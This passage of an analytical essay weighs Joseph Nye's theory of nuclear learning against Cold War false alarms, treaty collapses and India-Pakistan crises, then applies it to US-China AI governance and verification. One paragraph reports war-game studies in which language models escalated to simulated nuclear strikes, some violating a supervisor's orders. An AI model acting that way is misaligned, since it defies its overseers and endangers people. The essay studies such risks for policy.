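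Soviet scientists had also changed their minds about missile defence. By October 1967, four months after Kosygin told McNamara that defence was moral, a Soviet committee had decided that defending the whole country would not work and had cancelled the project. That looks like simple learning from research. It also makes the ABM Treaty easier to explain without assuming that McNamara persuaded anyone.

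Weber takes a position between the two camps. He thinks the superpowers' situation changed in the 1960s because each could retaliate against the other, and that their leaders adjusted to this unevenly, which is why the détente of the 1970s was limited and did not last. His account begins with weapons, but if both governments faced the same weapons and adjusted differently, beliefs are an obvious place to look for the reason.

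The explanation based on competition is well documented, at least on the American side. It does the most to weaken the case for learning on arms race stability, where that case was already thin. It explains much less about the hotline or the Soviet tip about the Kalahari test site.

### Luck

A government that wants to avoid war may still stumble into one if its warning systems or officers fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan argued that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons learn badly from accidents. Their systems are so complicated that faults combine in ways nobody planned for, and extra safety devices add new ways to fail. People who report mistakes also risk their careers.

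Two false alarms show the difficulty. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Duty officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system.

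The Air Force moved such testing to a separate site. On 3 June 1980 the screens showed incoming missiles again, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the cause was a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. The system continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Three days later there was another false alarm. The Air Force had learned from the first accident, but moving the tests did not prevent a different fault. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

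Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argued in 2017 that people who look back on nuclear crises give too much credit to control and too little to luck. This is a particular problem for the learning account. If officials survive a crisis through luck and conclude that they are good at managing crises, they have learned something false that may make them bolder next time.

Historians disagree about how many close calls there were. Many scholars believe Soviet leaders nearly mistook Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, for preparations to attack. Miles treats that story as a myth in *The War Scare That Wasn't*.

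The absence of nuclear war also does little to settle the question. If the risk of war is *p* each year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 2% |

A yearly risk of nuclear war of 5 per cent is hard to believe after 81 years without one. But a risk of 1 per cent is quite compatible with that record, and it would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next 81 years. Suppose someone began by thinking 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely. After 81 years without a nuclear war, the probability they give to the lower figure should rise only modestly, from 50 per cent to 92/(92 + 44), or about 68 per cent.

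The absence of a nuclear war also does not show that the risk fell. If the risk had been 2 per cent a year for the first 20 years, and the superpowers had then learned enough to cut it to 0.2 per cent, they would have had a 59 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a war. A steady risk of about 0.65 per cent a year, with no learning, gives the same chance.

Evidence of learning therefore has to come from changes in what people did. The United States used to keep bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs on board. One crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and another near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, and the Air Force then ended the flights. This supports Nye, though Sagan could fairly ask why one crash was not enough. The officers who distrusted their screens in 1979 were following a sensible rule to look for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Luck and learning may both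 have mattered, since a procedure like that gives people a better chance when something breaks.

### The treaties after 1987

Nye's article came out just before the most productive years of nuclear arms control. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned their countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side's inspectors check the other's compliance. START I followed in 1991 and made the first deep cuts in long-range weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

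Much of this no longer exists. Russia refused to amend the ABM Treaty to allow more American missile defences, and President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. In August 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026.

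Jervis said that states drop rules when their power or interests change, and the end of the ABM Treaty supports this. Maurer calls the American withdrawal the natural culmination of the treaty's founding principles. The American officials who had wanted an advantage saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready, and by the late 1990s their successors thought they were.

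Nye had allowed for such reversals. But if every treaty counts as learning and every collapse as forgetting, no event could count against his theory. A better defence is to look at what lasted. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement are still in force. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the world's arsenals have shrunk to about twelve thousand weapons. The measures that lasted best require little of either side and prevent accidents that neither wants. Those that failed had restricted weapons that at least one side had come to want. So simple learning seems to have lasted better than complex learning, if the superpowers did much complex learning at all.

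By the end of his life, Nye himself worried that nuclear weapons might spread further. *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (The Jordan Times, 2025), a column published after his death, credited government efforts with limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. Many other countries went without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to protect them, and he thought the Trump administration was weakening that trust. They had also seen Russia invade Ukraine after Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil. Nye wrote that non-proliferation rules can be useful without perfect compliance, but that once norms and institutions begin to erode, "it may be hard to stop".

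This argument is less confident than the one Nye made in 1987. It makes restraint depend heavily on American guarantees, which is close to the realist view.

### Newer nuclear states

If experience teaches caution, states that have had nuclear weapons for a long time should behave differently from those that acquired them recently. Michael Horowitz tested this statistically in 2009, using data on military disputes between states. He found that countries facing a threat or use of force were more likely to answer in kind when the dispute involved a new nuclear state than when it involved an experienced one. This fits the learning account, but the rivals of a nuclear state learn too, and the most experienced nuclear states are among the most powerful. With so few nuclear states, it is difficult to separate the effects of experience from those of power.

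India and Pakistan are a closer test. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and could study what the superpowers had done. India had also shown unusual restraint. Michael Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Learning* that no other nuclear state waited 24 years between tests.

Within a year of the 1998 tests, Pakistani troops had occupied high ground near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove many of them back but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line, and American pressure helped persuade Pakistan to withdraw. Khan and Jacobs (2014) report in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* that India concluded it could fight a limited war against a nuclear rival, and later declared a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Pakistan kept the option of first use and focused on tightening control of its weapons.

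In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other for most of the following year. India concluded that its mobilisation had forced Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistan believed its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Acting on these lessons, India worked on plans for quick conventional attacks, known as Cold Start, and Pakistan developed short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Both had learned, but by Knopf's standard they had learned the wrong way, because their conclusions made the next crisis more dangerous.

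Khan and Jacobs also found that American intervention had defused almost every crisis. The channels between the two governments prevented misunderstandings in peacetime but did not contain the crises. The two countries began a serious attempt at détente in 2003, but the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in November 2008 ended it.

The next big crisis went further. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including some in its Punjab heartland, and over four days the two sides attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles. India hit several Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May. Neither side used a nuclear weapon, and both described their strikes as limited, so they may have learned where to stop. But India bombed an air base next to Pakistan's army headquarters,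 whereas in 1999 it had kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly.

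## Whether nuclear learning gives hope for governing AI

Nye thought the nuclear record could help governments deal with later technologies, though he warned against taking historical analogies too literally. He applied its lessons to cyber security in 2011 and, much more briefly, to AI in 2024.

### Nye on cyber security and AI

By 2011 the World Wide Web was about two decades old, but Nye thought strategists understood cyber conflict only about as well as strategists in 1950 had understood nuclear weapons. In his essay on cyber security, he drew on the nuclear case to argue that governments learn slowly and unevenly, often after a crisis, and that rivals may reach similar beliefs long before they cooperate.

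New inventions also overturn early strategies. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie and his colleagues concluded that having more bombs than a rival would not guarantee an advantage, and that keeping enough to retaliate mattered more. Then the hydrogen bomb made it possible to fit enormous explosive power into the nose of a missile, and both sides built thousands of warheads. Nye compared the hydrogen bomb to the Web, which had made whole economies depend on networks that engineers had designed for a small community whose members knew each other.

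Civilian uses complicate strategy further. Private companies owned most of the internet, and about 90 per cent of military telephone and internet traffic passed over civilian networks. Companies also had a financial reason to hide break-ins, so governments lacked much of the evidence they needed. Nye advised governments to begin by cooperating against third parties, such as criminals and terrorists, much as the superpowers had begun with the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

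Nye turned to AI in July 2024, after a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, which brings together former officials, academics, business people and journalists. His column *Artificial intelligence and national security* (Oman Observer, 2024) does not mention nuclear learning, but it offers two nuclear precedents, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1978 agreement among nuclear exporters to hold back their most sensitive technology. He wrote that these suggested "some paths for AI", despite obvious differences. But he reported "little optimism" at Aspen about AI arms control, even though President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed the previous autumn to hold talks on AI.

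### Shared interests between rivals

Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made a fuller case for hope in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). They argued that the superpowers had found "islands of shared interests" even while competing. They wanted Biden and Xi to compare their views of AI's dangers in private, helped by a group of scientists from both countries. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, could come later. They dismissed calls to pause AI development or put it under a world body's control as repeats of nuclear proposals that had failed because they asked leading states to give up sovereignty.

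Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*, explained how such interests can arise without trust. Each superpower would have liked to be the only nuclear state. Failing that, it preferred one nuclear rival to a few, and a few to many, so the two could work together against proliferation. Each also wanted the other to keep its weapons locked. Similarly, the United States and China could both want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and each could want the other to stay in control of its own AI systems.

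This is close to Nye's account of the Cold War. In 2011, Nye cited a 1989 essay by Allison alongside his own 1987 article. But neither of Allison's pieces on AI cites the 1987 article, so the resemblance does not show that Nye influenced them.

Other writers on AI mostly borrow different parts of nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies and sorted them by problem: early attempts to control a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and safety regulation at home. The studies often use the IAEA as a model, and several treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of uranium, an input that governments could track or withhold.

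One study that Hatz reviews comes close to Nye's view, though she does not discuss him. Boudreaux and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons would help both. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what makes AI competition stable.

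### A general-purpose technology

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think comparing AI to nuclear weapons misleads policymakers. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI developers need no equally scarce input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken advanced ones into China, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. Anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it.

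Horowitz and Kahn also point out that AI has uses across the economy and companies profit from spreading it widely. A state with even one crude nuclear weapon has crossed an important threshold, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that almost every country uses.

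The difficulty of restricting access to AI is a strong objection to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a weaker one to Nye's theory. Governments can learn that a danger is real even if they can't control who has the technology. The US-Soviet hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement did not depend on controlling uranium. The standards bodies that Horowitz and Kahn recommend are regimes in Nye's sense.

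Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the best governance model depends on how AI develops. Governance like that of nuclear technology may suit AI that could do great harm, takes large resources to build and relies on equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI is easy to obtain, genetic engineering would be a closer comparison.

### Time to learn

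The superpowers Nye studied took about two decades to reach their main agreements, but governments may have much less time with AI. Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years. In his 2024 column, Nye gave a wider range of a few years to a few decades for the arrival of machines much smarter than people.

At the long end of that range, governments would have as much time as the superpowers had, but at the short end they would have far less than the eighteen years between Hiroshima and the hotline.

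Governments can save time by borrowing existing institutions. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. But changing what a government wants may take much longer. India and Pakistan had the Cold War to study and still drew dangerous lessons from their own crises.

Rapid technical change also makes treaties harder to write. Missiles with multiple warheads, for example, undercut SALT I. Kissinger and Allison concluded that AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations, and that restraints had to be in place before countries built AI into their security systems.

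### Learning from a crisis

The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders on both sides, and they survived to act on what they had learned. An AI crisis might not offer the same chance to learn. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but Nye noted that malicious code can sit unnoticed in a power grid and be hard to trace when activated. If an AI system caused harm, officials might disagree about whether the cause was a rival, a criminal, a careless user or the system itself, and each government could draw the lesson it preferred. The first unmistakable failure might also be too large to recover from.

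Nye thought governments could learn more from cyber attacks than from nuclear war because there were many small attacks to study. The same may be true of AI accidents, if companies report them and small failures resemble large ones.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. Each could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models produced similar results, including simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

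Officials can learn from such results without waiting for a disaster, as they once learned from studies of uranium supply. But Nye also described how nuclear strategists came to mistake their calculations for descriptions of real war. Having a model play a president in a text game differs from using one in an actual command system, so the experiments are more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how likely they are.

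### The value of a lead

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, states have a reason to hold back because they care about later rounds. A state that expects to win the AI race permanently may see no such reason.

Suppose a state that builds while its rival shows restraint has a probability *q* of gaining a permanent lead, worth 5 to it in every later round. If it fails, the rival retaliates for ever and each gets 1. With the same payoffs as before, restraint is at least as good as cheating when

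3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*(5*q* + 1 − *q*)/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/[2(1 − *q*)] for any *q* below 1. If a permanent lead is impossible, the threshold is 0.5, as it was before. At a probability of one in four, it rises to about 0.67. At one in two, it reaches 1, so even a very patient state would cheat. Caring about the future no longer helps, because the future is what the winner gets.

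The result changes if officials come to believe that a permanent lead would bring only 3 a round, the same as mutual restraint, because the winner might lose control of its own systems. Even with a one-in-two chance of gaining the lead, a state would then choose restraint if its *w* were at least two thirds. If leaders learned from experience or research that winning is worth less than they had thought, cooperation could therefore become possible where patience alone was not enough.

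Leaders do not talk as if they have learned this lesson. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), rivals might still agree to warn each other about large AI projects if neither expects a small lead to last. A rival that is ahead and expects a lasting monopoly would lose by giving such warnings.

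Horowitz and Kahn unintentionally give some support to the hopeful side. If AI's value rises gradually, a brief lead is less likely to decide the competition, and rivals must still consider later rounds. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could be an exception, though they call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept".

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another answer, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A believable threat would lower *q*. But the saboteur would have to discover the project in time, and attacking a rival's data centres could start a war.

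### Private developers

Governments owned the bomb and employed the people who understood it best, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Allison points out that these companies choose which models to train and what to reveal about them. Officials may therefore learn of a danger late, or only from a company with money at stake. Allison considers nationalising the companies a fantasy in present-day America. He also doubts that the government will do much to limit AI in the coming decade without a catastrophe.

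Companies also compete with each other, and Nye noted in 2011 that antitrust laws made it harder for firms to cooperate on security. Giving a regulator more power may not be enough. The American bodies that oversaw atomic energy ended up promoting the industry, and AI is already a far larger business than nuclear power was in the 1950s.

But private experts can carry ideas between countries when officials are not talking. Nye gave some credit to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met informally. Companies are also subject to national law, so a government that changed its mind could order its companies to keep records and admit inspectors. Daley imagines an agreement working this way.

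### Verification

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. Daley argues that each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept and how much spying it feared inspectors might do, and that neither came from science.

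Seismologists could not settle whether three or seven inspections a year were enough. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would really have gone to the most suspicious sites first, but even then neither three nor seven inspections would have guaranteed finding the test.

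Daley's example for AI is an agreement requiring both countries to declare any training run above a certain amount of computing and let monitors check it. Data centres are visible, and operators could keep records that are hard to alter. But records detailed enough to reassure a rival might also reveal how a company trains its models. If the company hides more, the rival has more doubts, which opponents of the deal at home can use to demand more inspection. Better AI tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also expose more secrets.

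Nuclear inspectors could often measure something physical. Under the INF Treaty, they measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Baker is more hopeful. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, he argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. That might work for large training runs, but it would do little about a model that people have already copied.

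### Talks between the United States and China

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments went further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both steps from the Chinese side. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House used the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government used "AI", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

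The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report notes that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

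Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", though a single news report is weak evidence for such a broad claim. It also reported that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the other leaders at Shenzhen that he opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

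Both governments seem to have worried about losing human control before they agreed to keep it, which is some evidence that they learned independently. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation, and the Pentagon had long required a human to take part in decisions to fire. The two governments are further apart on the wider danger, since Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

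The incident channel looks like simple learning. Each country still wants to lead in AI but has found an easy way to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding. Lonergan classes the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they limit neither side's AI and include no verification. Their usefulness will depend partly on details such as what counts as an incident. If the governments define that differently, they could repeat the confusion over the declaration of good conduct that the superpowers signed in 1972.

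None of this amounts to complex learning. A government that had changed its priorities might delay a powerful model for safety or let its rival monitor a training run, but neither government has agreed to do either. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions comes closest, because it could slow an army down in battle, but it will be hard to keep in a war. Nye observed in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the links between Ukrainian soldiers and their devices, so the Ukrainians programmed the devices to fire without a human command.
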